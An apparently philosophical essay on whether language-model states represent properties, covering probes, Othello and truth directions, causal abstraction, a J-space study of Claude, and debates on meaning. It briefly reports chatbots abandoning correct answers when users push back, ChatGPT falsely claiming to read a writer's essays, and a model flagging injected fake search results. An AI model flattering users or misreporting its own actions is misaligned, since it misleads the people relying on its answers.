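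A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property of the text from a model's activations. To test whether activations carry information about tense, researchers record them for thousands of sentences, label each sentence "past" or "present", and train the probe to predict the labels. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a fixed weight and adds up the results, which measures how far the activations point in one direction. If the probe labels new sentences correctly, the activations carry information about tense.

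A model may not use the information that a probe detects in its activations. To test whether it does, researchers change the activations until the probe reads "present" instead of "past", run the remaining layers, and check whether the model's next words change to match.

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposed three conditions for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property, and used probes to test them:

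1. The pattern carries information about the property.
2. The system uses that information to perform some task.
3. The pattern can misrepresent the property, which would explain some of the system's failures at the task.

*Representation in large language models* (2025) accepts conditions much like the first two but rejects the third, arguing that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains success or failure by itself. That seems right, since a later layer might process an accurate state incorrectly. But the third condition is worth keeping, because a state that could never be wrong would only track something rather than represent it.

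Harding's three conditions take the property as given. What counts as a mistake depends on which property we choose, as with the frog and the pellet. *Use and usability* (2026) makes the same point about a state that responds both to faces and to things that look like faces. The conditions can therefore confirm that a state represents a given property, but another property might meet them equally well.

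### Black and white, or mine and theirs

In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares, and each move turns over any of the opponent's discs that it traps in a line. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model on millions of lists of random legal moves, such as "D3, C5, F6", without giving it the rules or any pictures of the board. The model learned to produce legal moves almost always, and Li and colleagues wanted to know whether it kept track of the discs.

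Linear probes got about a fifth of the squares wrong when classifying each as black, white or empty, while a probe with an extra layer got fewer than 2% wrong. Li and colleagues then changed the activations until this second probe classified a disc as the opposite colour. The model's next moves mostly fitted the altered board, even when no legal game could have produced it. So the activations carried information about the board, the model used that information, and falsifying it led to corresponding mistakes.

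Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, noticed that the model has to predict moves for both players in turn. They trained linear probes with new labels, marking each disc as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("theirs"). These probes were right more than 99% of the time, and pushing the activations along the probes' directions changed the model's moves as expected.

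A little algebra shows why colour had been so much harder to read. Let m be 1 if a disc is "mine" and −1 if it is "theirs", and let t be 1 on black's turn and −1 on white's. A disc is black when m and t are equal. Suppose a linear probe had only m and t as inputs. Its score, am + bt + c, would have to be positive for black discs and negative for white ones.

- For black discs, a + b + c > 0 and −a − b + c > 0. Adding these gives c > 0.
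- For white discs, a − b + c < 0 and −a + b + c < 0. Adding these gives c < 0.

No choice of weights can satisfy both. A more complex probe can in effect multiply m by t, which gives the colour.

Whether the later finding corrected the content or only redescribed it depends on which state we mean. The activations as a whole also encode whose turn it is, so anyone who can read ownership from them can work out colour, and vice versa. For the whole state, "black and white" and "mine and theirs" describe the same board and are accurate in the same cases. But the single direction that the linear probe found corresponds to black discs on black's turn and white discs on white's. If it meant "black", it would be wrong on white's turns, so reading that direction as "mine" was a correction.

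The experiments did not fully settle what the direction represents. It could represent "belongs to the player about to move" or, equally well, "same colour as the next disc to be played". In Othello, a disc has one of these properties if and only if it has the other, so no probe or intervention could determine which one the direction represents.

Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, found similar states in a model trained on written chess games, and read from them the positions of the pieces and an estimate of a player's skill. Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, gave Othello models further training to reconstruct the board. The models often produced the wrong board, but one that allowed the same legal next moves. This is compatible with the probe results, because it tests what a model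 relies on when it learns something new. It suggests that some of these models sort boards more by which moves they allow than by where every disc is.

### Whether a probe can find truth

Other researchers have looked for a state that marks statements as true. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, trained probes on statements labelled true or false. Burns and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, did without labels. They relied on the fact that a statement and its negation have opposite truth values. If a probe gives the statement a score of p and its negation a score of q, both between 0 and 1, training tries to make this quantity as small as possible:

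(p − (1 − q))² + (min(p, q))²

The first term is zero if the two scores add up to 1, and the second stops the probe from giving everything a score of one half.

Levinstein and Herrmann tested both methods in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* and found that probes trained on ordinary statements often failed on simple negations of those statements. They also objected that a probe might pass every test and still track something correlated with truth, such as common belief. For example, many people wrongly believe that the colour red enrages bulls. A probe that tracked truth would give this claim 0 and its negation 1, making the quantity (0 − 0)² + 0² = 0. A probe that tracked common belief would give them 1 and 0, making it (1 − 1)² + 0² = 0. Both results are perfect, so the method of Burns and colleagues can't distinguish the two probes.

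The failure with negation now has a good explanation. In *Truth Is Universal*, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) found two directions in the activations. One separates true statements from false ones in general. The other also separates them, but its sign reverses for negated statements. Suppose that a true affirmative statement scores 1 on each direction and a false one scores −1. Training a probe only on affirmative statements doesn't favor either direction, so the probe might add them, which gives 2 for true and −2 for false. A true negated statement then scores 1 − 1 = 0, and a false one scores −1 + 1 = 0, so the probe can't distinguish them. As with the Othello probes, the activations contained the information, but the training labels mixed it with something else.

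*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) had already shown that interventions along such directions can make a model treat false statements as true, which is evidence that models use the information. But when Haller and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge Is Brittle*, reworded statements without changing their meaning, probes got worse at separating true from false as the wording became less like the models' training text. So these probes may partly detect how familiar a sentence looks. Truth, familiarity and common belief don't always coincide, so better experiments can separate them, though experiments can't separate the two readings of "mine".

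### Several explanations of one network

Researchers often want to explain a whole computation, not just a single state. They look for a circuit, the part of a network that performs the computation, and an algorithm that the circuit carries out. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues (2025) tested whether the usual standards identify a single explanation. They trained networks on simple logical functions, such as "exactly one of the two inputs is true", and kept the networks small enough to search exhaustively. Dozens of circuits within one network could reproduce its behaviour perfectly, and a single circuit could have hundreds of interpretations, depending on which activations counted as true (the same gate can compute AND or OR, depending on this choice). More than one algorithm also passed the intervention tests.

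In causal abstraction, researchers match each step of an algorithm with some feature of a network's activations. The match is good if changing the feature has the same effect on the network's output as changing the step has on the algorithm's. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter et al., 2025) proves that, under fairly mild assumptions, any network matches any algorithm if the mapping between them can be as complicated as we like. The paper also tests such mappings on untrained language models with random weights. The task was to complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name. The mappings matched the models perfectly to an algorithm that can do this task, even though the models couldn't do it.

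This is a version of the claim that a rock computes everything, and the remedies are similar. The usual one is to allow only linear mappings, so that the mapping can't do the computation itself. In the Othello case, this rule favours "mine" over "black" as a description of what the network represents. But the rule helps only if networks store information linearly. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025) lists linearity among several common assumptions that may be false, and adds that a feature may have more than one representation in the same model. Sutter and colleagues conclude that without some assumption about how networks encode information, we have no basis for deciding how complex a mapping to allow.

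In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) suggest testing whether a mapping generalises, so that one fitted to some inputs predicts what interventions will do on new ones. Researchers can also repeat every analysis on an untrained network and distrust any method that succeeds there. Méloux and colleagues think that several explanations may be acceptable if we only want to predict and control a network, but that we need stricter standards if only one can be the right account of how it works.

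Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, report a proof by Gröger and colleagues that the number of possible accidental correlations between a model's activations and a given property grows with the model's size. This matters for the claim that large models trained on different data come to represent the world in the same way. When Gröger and colleagues corrected for these correlations, much of the apparent agreement between models disappeared.

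Success with one probe and one intervention is weak evidence that a state has a particular content, unless someone has also tried the alternatives. But the results above don't show that all explanations are equally good. The untrained models in Sutter and colleagues' experiment would fail Harding's second condition, because they can't do the task.

### The J-space in Claude

Researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, tried to find out which of a model's states it can report and reason with. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Lindsey and colleagues, 2026) draws on global workspace theory, a theory of human consciousness. According to the theory, most processes in the brain work separately, and information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many of them at once. People can then talk about the information and use it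 for whatever they are doing. The researchers looked for states in Claude that play this role, without taking a position on whether Claude has experiences.

They started from what the model is ready to say. At each layer, they calculated how a tiny change in the activations for one token would change the last layer's activations for that token and later ones. They averaged the results over 1,000 texts. In symbols, if h is the list of activations at token t and layer ℓ, they computed

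J = average of ∂h(last layer, t′) / ∂h(layer ℓ, t), for t′ at or after t

A matrix of this kind is called a Jacobian, so the method is named the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. It gives each token in the vocabulary a direction in the activations. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) explains that a small push in that direction raises the token's score more, on average, than an equal push in any other direction. The averaging picks out what the model is disposed to say in many situations, not just what it is about to say in one. The J-space consists of the activations that combine a small number of these directions, usually no more than 25.

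The lens often shows words that appear in neither the question nor the answer. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about a painting, the lens showed "nine" and then, at later layers, "seven". Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model answered 8, and the lens showed "spider". Gurnee and colleagues then replaced the "spider" direction with the one for "ant", and the answer changed to 6. Across 50 such questions, swapping the unspoken step for another of the same type produced the matching answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

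Swapping the unspoken step, "spider", worked at earlier layers than swapping the answer, "8". This suggests that the model went through two steps, and not just that the direction for "spider" contains a little of the direction for "8".

In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues fitted an ordinary probe for the unspoken step in 90 questions and divided its direction into a part inside the J-space and a part outside. The inside part accounted for only about 10 to 15% of the direction's variance, but swapping it changed the answer 61% of the time. Swapping the rest changed the answer 28% of the time, and only 6% if they also held the relevant part of the J-space fixed. Most of the information the probe detected about the step therefore played little part in the reasoning.

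Neel Nanda, who leads a team at Google DeepMind that studies how language models work internally, tried to repeat the experiments with Qwen 3.6 27B, a smaller model that anyone can download. In Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, he says he replicated the core claims, though the effect on what the model reported was weak. The experiments on arithmetic and on planning rhymes failed, which he thinks may be due to his own errors or to the model being less capable. On questions with an unspoken intermediate step, swapping the answer worked better than swapping the step, so the Qwen result is not evidence of two-step reasoning. Nanda does find the evidence from Claude convincing.

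### Reportable states and merely tracked ones

Gurnee and colleagues tested which tasks depend on the J-space by giving Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and replacing the "Spanish" direction with the "French" one. When asked what language the passage was in, the model answered "French". When asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected an inserted French sentence. Some state in the model must have still tracked the language, but the model didn't use that state to answer questions about the language.

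The contrast is even clearer with line length. To continue a passage with regular line breaks, a model has to keep track of how many characters each line contains. While Sonnet 4.5 did this, no numbers appeared in the J-space, and swapping the directions for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties didn't move the line breaks. Numbers did appear when Gurnee and colleagues asked how long a line was. The model answered 46, or 65 after the swap. When they asked for the first letter of that number, it answered "F", or "S" after the swap.

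With its strongest J-space directions removed, Sonnet 4.5 could still judge whether a text was positive or negative and answer multiple-choice questions about facts, but it lost almost all its ability to answer questions that required an unspoken intermediate step.

The experiments separate states that the model can report and reason with from states that only guide one task. This distinction is close to the one Stich drew between beliefs and the isolated states of early vision. It doesn't separate representations from non-representations, since the state that tracks line length may well meet Harding's conditions for the task of breaking lines. A word's presence in the J-space also doesn't show that the model is using it. When the model was only continuing the passage, "Spanish" appeared there about as often, but changing it made no difference.

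The method selects directions that lead to words, so we would expect the J-space to affect what the model reports. But this selection doesn't explain why the same directions matter for finding the number of legs on an unnamed animal, or why they matter so little for continuing a passage in Spanish.

In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache compare the J-space with the human workspace, whose theory they helped develop. They regard the discovery of the J-space as a landmark and see close parallels between the two spaces in reportability, limited capacity and the wide influence of their contents. They also point out that the brain's workspace depends on signals that travel back and forth between regions, whereas information passes through a language model's layers in one direction, and the model can loop only by reading its own output. They add that Claude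 has no body and no lasting memory of its conversations.

Their comments led to new experiments. In the human brain, a stimulus near the threshold of awareness tends either to enter the workspace fully or to fade away. Gurnee and colleagues tested for something similar by blending the activations for two countries' names in varying proportions. In the early layers, the activations reflected the proportions of the blend. From a little over a third of the way through the model, they switched sharply to one country or the other. The J-space also held less than it first seemed to. About 25 directions are active at once, but when the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of the words were present at any point.

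Another new experiment resembles the exclusion tasks that people with blindsight find hard. Claude read a passage about croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower, and had to name either the country the passage suggested or a different one. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the direction for "France" from the early layers of the workspace, the model could still name France when asked for the suggested country. But when asked for a different country, it wrongly named France about five times as often as it had before the removal. The "France" state in those layers seems to be needed for avoiding the obvious answer, which a reflex-like association between croissants and France would not explain.

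Also in the external commentary, Butlin, Shiller and colleagues think there is strong evidence that Claude has a privileged set of accessible states, but less evidence that these form a single, connected workspace. Different states might be accessible through separate mechanisms, and the lens would still pick them all out because each one leads the model to produce words. Butlin and colleagues also suspect that the J-space only approximates whatever the model uses, because many concepts have no single token.

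A more basic limit is that the lens produces a list of words rather than a judgement. Gurnee and colleagues point out that a readout of "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the model connects them. Chalmers (2025) had already made the general point in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active in a system, it might be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even if we knew which, it could be a goal, a belief or a supposition.

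The same problem affects a readout from Claude Opus 4.5. When someone gave the model made-up search results, the lens showed the words "fake", "fraud" and "injection", and the model left the results out of its answer. This behaviour supports the interpretation that the model had judged the results to be fake, but the words alone would also fit a model that was only considering the possibility.

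## Whether language models have thoughts with determinate content

When someone asks a current language model where Paris is, it answers that Paris is in France, and we might naturally say that it believes this. According to Chalmers, a standing belief would lie in the model's weights, the numbers set during training, while an occurrent judgement would lie in its activations as it produces an answer. Only the judgement could be a thought, because a thought happens at a particular time. Experiments show that some of a model's internal states carry information and take part in reasoning. Whether any of them has the content that Paris is in France depends on what gives a state its content. A similar question arises about the meaning of the model's written answer.

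### Whether the answer means anything

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue as follows:

1. A string of words has a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if its producer has the right communicative intentions.
2. Language models do not have these intentions.
3. So their outputs have no literal meaning.

To support the first premise, Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine that Sita says "A bat is stuck in the window" because she thinks she sees the animal. The object is obviously a piece of sports equipment, and everyone assumes that is what she means. Most people would still judge that she said something false, so her intention seems to settle what she said. They extend the point to unambiguous words, because the same marks could belong to infinitely many possible languages. The intention can be implicit, and Sita has it if her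 thought about the animal explains why she says "bat".

To support the second premise, they point out that developers train models to predict tokens. They also claim that a model encodes "bat" the same way whichever kind of bat a text is about. That is true only of the numbers that enter the first layer. Later layers take the context into account, as Schüle explains in *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2024), so models do have states that can distinguish the two kinds of bat, though this doesn't settle what those states are about.

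Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen think a model can borrow the meanings of its words. If all a student has read about Peano is the false claim that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, she can still refer to him, because she got the name from people who use it for him. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply, following Kripke, that she must intend to use the name as those people do. If she had just liked the sound of the name and given it to her pet aardvark, she would not be referring to the mathematician.

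Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, accept that chatbots probably lack communicative intentions but reject the first premise. Their example is a doctor who points at a hospital room and tells a nurse, "She should receive her medication in two hours." He doesn't know that the patients have swapped rooms or that his watch has stopped. The nurse treats the wrong patient at the wrong time but can fairly claim to have followed his instructions, because his words had a meaning he did not intend. Stone and Stojnić add that critics of chatbots also need the outputs to have meanings. For example, ChatGPT falsely told the writer Amanda Guinzburg that it was reading her essays, and this statement could not have been false unless it had a meaning.

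Hattiangadi and Schoubye could answer that the doctor at least intended to speak English. But a model's training on English text and its use by English readers seem enough to determine which language its sentences are in. Hattiangadi and Schoubye compare a model's outputs to a trail in the sand that an ant accidentally left in the shape of a sentence, which people can only pretend is meaningful. The comparison seems weak, because a model doesn't produce English by accident.

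Stone and Stojnić probably have the stronger argument here, but they set aside whether the model itself means anything. A station sign can display a true statement that a train is late without thinking that it is. On Hattiangadi and Schoubye's account, intending to say that Paris is in France requires a thought with that content. If they are right, we can't decide whether the second premise is true until we know what the model's states are about.

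### Words or the world

The most obvious rival to the city is the text. Suppose that a state in a model becomes active 1,000 times, always when a text says that some city is in France. In 970 of these cases the city really is in France, and the other 30 come from novels, jokes and mistakes. Then:

- P(the text says so | active) = 1,000/1,000 = 1
- P(the city is in France | active) = 970/1,000 = 0.97

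By Dretske's definition, the state carries information about the text, not the city. The text comes between the state and the city, just as the image on the farmer's retina came between his "horse" state and the horse.

A defender can reply that the same argument would wrongly imply that someone who knows Paris only from books has beliefs about books, not about Paris. Fodor's reply about cows also applies here. "Paris", "the French capital" and a description of the view from Notre-Dame might all activate the state, in many languages, so it is hard to find one piece of text for the state to be about. This makes the city a better candidate than it would be if the state responded only to the letters P-a-r-i-s, but it doesn't rule out a more abstract candidate, such as what people write about Paris.

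Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever propose that a name used by a language model refers to the dominant causal source of the information connected with that name in training. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that millions of people are called Muhammad, so if a famous boxer is the dominant source for the name, a model that tells another Muhammad his credit score is talking about the boxer. The proposal handles such cases better if we apply it to the activations that a name produces in a particular context, since these can differ from one Muhammad to another.

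### What training selects for

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined an octopus that taps a telegraph cable between two English-speaking castaways, learns the patterns in their messages and starts to answer in their place. It has never encountered a coconut, so its messages about coconuts seem to mean nothing to it. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière 2023) asks what would connect a language model's states to the world. Researchers use "grounding" for several things, such as linking a word to sights and movements, to other words or to entries in a database, but the paper points out that these only link one representation to another.

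They illustrate this with an imaginary implant that records everything millions of people see, hear and do. A network that learned to predict the next few seconds of such recordings would connect the word "football" with the sight of a ball and the feeling of kicking one. But it would still only be predicting recordings. Training a model on pictures as well as text is therefore not enough to make its states about the world.

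Landau and Keren's own answer draws on teleosemantics and on Shea's requirement that the system exploit the information a state carries. On Shea's view, the relevant functions can come from learning as well as evolution. They explain that Shea thinks Swampman's states would have no settled content at first, but would acquire it as Swampman learned from feedback, and a machine's states could acquire content in the same way.

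In its initial training, a model improves only by predicting text. If the texts had put Paris in Italy, a state that led to "Italy" would have scored better. So training kept the state because it correlated with the texts, and its function seems to be to predict text. Chalmers suggests that predicting text very well may require mostly true beliefs about the world. Even if so, the facts would matter to training only because the texts reflect them.

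Later training can change this. People compare a model's answers, and developers adjust the model to give more of the kind people prefer. If people prefer the correct answer about Paris, the location of Paris helps explain why training kept the state. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that some models trained this way have states that are about the world.

However, people reward answers they believe. Stone and Stojnić cite research by Sharma and colleagues, who found that chatbots often repeat users' misconceptions and abandon correct answers when users challenge them. A state that such training favours may have the function of producing answers people approve of, which in the case of Paris are also the true ones. Developers also train models on problems that a program can check, such as whether some code runs. This reduces the role of opinion, but it selects for accuracy about code rather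 than cities. A better case would be a model that books trains and gets a reward only if the traveller arrives in Paris.

Schüle doubts that later training matters so much, because he thinks it mainly controls a model's output without significantly changing its internal representations. This is a good objection if content depends on how a state is built. But on a teleosemantic theory, a state can gain a new function without changing, as the state of Dennett's drinks machine did when its owners moved it to Panama.

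Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, think that models avoid the grounding problem without solving it, because they use content that people have already connected to the world. On their account, an answer is sound if every proposition a user reads into it is one that a well-informed person could have drawn from reliable sources. This is a sensible standard, but it leaves the user to give the answer its content. Most people's knowledge of Paris is also second-hand, but according to Floridi and colleagues, people differ from models because they also have direct experience of the world.

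*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what grounding achieves if it is not evidence of understanding. Grounding would at least make a model's state correct or mistaken about, for example, Paris, rather than about what someone is likely to write next.

### Structure without reference

An inferential-role theorist need not require a link to the city. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argue that models capture much of the meaning of words by capturing how words are related. Some evidence for this comes from an experiment, described by Coelho Mollo and Millière, in which Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick gave GPT-3, an early language model, a few colour words with their numerical codes, such as 255, 0, 0 for red. The model was then good at giving the codes for other colour words, so its states seem to reflect how similar colours are to one another.

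Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that the same structure can fit different subjects. A model may use "and" according to the rules of logic, but an electrical gate can follow the same pattern with bright and dim lights. They hold that the pattern makes "and" mean conjunction only if the sentences joined by "and" already express propositions.

They also imagine a community whose language has the grammar of English but very different meanings. If its texts had the same statistical patterns as ours, a model trained on them would learn the same weights. This is true, but such texts would be harder to produce than the example suggests. If "Paris" meant Rome and nothing else changed, people would write that Paris is in Italy. To keep the texts the same, the meanings of "France" and of the words for rivers, kings and railway lines would have to change too. So the structure of the texts rules out many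 interpretations that change only a few meanings. It doesn't rule out those that change all the meanings together, but Quine argued that nothing people say or do rules those out either.

Chalmers suggests that for many purposes we can describe a system's states using only content that depends on the system itself, such as "the clear liquid around here" instead of "water". A language model's state about Paris might be described as being about "the big city on the Seine with the Eiffel Tower". This description helps predict what the model will do, but "city" and "tower" then need contents of their own.

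### Reading a model's beliefs from its mechanisms

In 1974, David Lewis asked how someone who knew every physical fact about a man could work out what he believes, desires and means. Chalmers proposes a similar project, propositional interpretability, for AI. The aim is to work out a system's attitudes to propositions from its structure, weights, activations and history, along with relevant facts about its surroundings. In the long term, Chalmers wants a "thought log", which for a chess program might record the goal of winning, a judgement with a probability of 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move.

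Chalmers avoids arguments about whether machines have minds by allowing generalised attitudes that even a thermostat can have, such as representing the temperature as 60 degrees and having the goal of 70. This makes the project easier to start, but it means an entry in the log is not evidence of a thought.

Such a log would need a theory of content. Chalmers thinks the theory should probably combine information, which depends on a state's causes, with use, which depends on its effects. Information works well for perception but less well for ideas such as democracy, and theories based on use often leave content indeterminate. Combining them would exclude more candidate contents. But to write "Paris is in France" in the log rather than "people write that Paris is in France", we would have to decide which causes and which uses matter most, and the theories disagree about this.

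An interpretationist like Dennett would choose whichever interpretation makes the best overall sense of the model. The belief that Paris is in France does very well, since it predicts that the model will recommend euros to a visitor and suggest learning some French. But one could also say that the model aims to continue a text as a knowledgeable person would, and believes that such a person would put Paris in France. This predicts the same advice. It also predicts that the model will write a story in which Paris is in Spain if asked, although someone who prefers the simpler interpretation can explain the story as pretence, as we would with a novelist.

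There may therefore be no single best interpretation. Lewis's preference for natural contents would exclude undetached parts of Paris, but it helps less in choosing between cities and what people write about them, since both are ordinary subjects. Pautz would add that the beliefs of a model without experience, like those of a zombie, would be massively indeterminate. Dennett would not object to a tie between interpretations, because he accepts that people's beliefs can be indeterminate in the same way.

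### Association without inference

Daniel Stoljar and Zhihe Vincent Zhang argue that language models don't think, because a thinker must be mostly rational and models would not be. If a model reasoned at all, they say, it would keep drawing conclusions about the world from premises about words. Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026), in *How LLMs Might Think*, reply that bad reasoning is still reasoning, as when a pupil makes an incorrect inference in a maths exercise. But they suspect that models don't infer anything, and that if models do think, their thinking is probably only associative.

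Gottlieb and colleagues test whether a mental transition is associative by looking at what can change it. Someone who was sick after eating a certain fish may feel ill whenever she smells it, even if she knows that poison in the sauce made her sick. Argument can't break the association. It fades only if she smells the fish many times without getting sick, or if the smell comes to be paired with something pleasant. Gottlieb and colleagues count a transition as associative if only methods like these can directly change it.

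They think models fit this description. If a model has learned to follow "sleep" with "furiously", further training on texts in which people sleep peacefully will weaken the link, much as a dog stops salivating at a bell that no longer brings food. Low ratings for rude answers work like an electric shock. A user can give the model reasons in conversation, but Gottlieb and colleagues point out that a conversation doesn't change the model's weights. If beliefs lie in the weights, the model can't come to believe what the user tells it, so the user's remark can't be the model's reason for anything.

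This last step is doubtful. A man with severe amnesia may form no lasting beliefs during a conversation, but he can still follow an argument and withdraw a claim. A model's activations might likewise contain judgements that last only as long as the conversation. The way a system learned something also doesn't show what it learned. For example, a child who learns long division through praise and correction is still calculating.

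Models also do things that fixed associations don't easily explain. Gottlieb and colleagues accept that it doesn't look much like associative learning when a model is given 1 paired with 3, 2 with 5 and 3 with 7, and then pairs 4 with 9. A current model can also follow an instruction to write "red" if a city is in France and "blue" if it isn't, and can follow the opposite instruction just as easily. A learned link between France and red would not explain both. This kind of flexibility would count in favour of unconscious inference in people.

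If Gottlieb and colleagues were right, though, models would have no thoughts in the relevant sense. They assume that associating two ideas does not predicate one of the other. A link from PARIS to FRANCE could be equally strong in a system that represented Paris as being in France, as governing France or as having left it, so the link alone has no content that could be true or false.

### Whether experience would help

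On Pitt's view, a language model without experience has only encodings, like those on a computer's hard drive. Horgan and Graham's approach would allow it as-if content, and on Kriegel's account its states could derive content from how an ideal interpreter would respond to them. The best argument for all these views is that nothing except experience seems to settle whether a state is about Paris, the texts about Paris or Paris's undetached parts. But as with people, this argument depends on the claim that no physical theory could ever settle it. Nobody has established that claim, or whether language models have experiences.

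*Understanding without Consciousness* (Sassoli de Bianchi and Sassoli de Bianchi) argues that a model can understand meaning without being conscious of it. It compares meaning to the mathematical concept of a group. Once Évariste Galois had introduced the concept, groups had many properties that no one was yet aware of. The example shows that there can be truths about a concept that nobody has thought of, but not that a system whose states match those truths understands them.

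But consciousness might not be enough. In *Consciousness, normativity, and intrinsic meaning in large language models*, Krzanowski (2025) gives the example of someone copying hieroglyphs. She can copy them consciously and with a definite goal without her copying having any content that is correct or incorrect about what they describe. A conscious language model might be in the same position with its tokens.

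This is a good objection to the idea that adding any kind of experience to a model would give its words meaning. It is less effective against Pitt, who could say that the copyist's thoughts are determinate but are about shapes. A conscious model would then need the experience of thinking about Paris, not just the experience of processing tokens.

### What it would take to believe that Paris is in France

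The model's belief has determinate content only if something settles whether the relevant state is about the city of Paris, the word "Paris", or what people write about Paris. Experiments could rule out the word. Suppose that a model reads a story in which Paris changes its name to Lutetia. If the same state becomes active for "Lutetia" and leads the model to put Lutetia in France, the state follows the city's description and not its name. To rule out what people write about Paris, we would need cases where the texts and the world disagree. If a model had access to reliable maps and cameras, and rejected what most texts said when the maps and cameras contradicted it, the model would be treating the texts as evidence about something other than the texts, and it would be harder to deny that its state was about that thing.

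No experiment would show that a model's thought is about Paris rather than the undetached parts of Paris, but the same is true of a person's thought. Those who think that more natural contents are better candidates can apply that rule to both. Those who think that only experience can exclude the undetached parts will say that the person's thought is determinate and the model's is not, unless the model has the right experience.

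The content is judgeable by the model only if the model can accept or reject it. Chalmers discusses an experiment that shows what this might involve. Kevin Meng and colleagues altered GPT-J, a much weaker model than today's, so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The altered model also advised people who wanted to see the tower to travel to Rome, so the change affected more than one sentence. But it did not complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower". Someone who had accepted that the tower was in Rome could normally draw both conclusions.

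A model that judges must also be able to consider a content without accepting it, as people do when they ask whether Paris is in France or suppose that it isn't. So its states must differ depending on whether it accepts a content or merely represents it, and this difference must respond to reasons. Smithies would say that even this is not judging unless the content is accessible to consciousness. If he is wrong, the way a model revises what it accepts is important evidence of whether it judges. It may have rejected the claim that Paris is in France as false if it drops the claim because a map contradicts it, but not if it drops the claim whenever a user seems annoyed.
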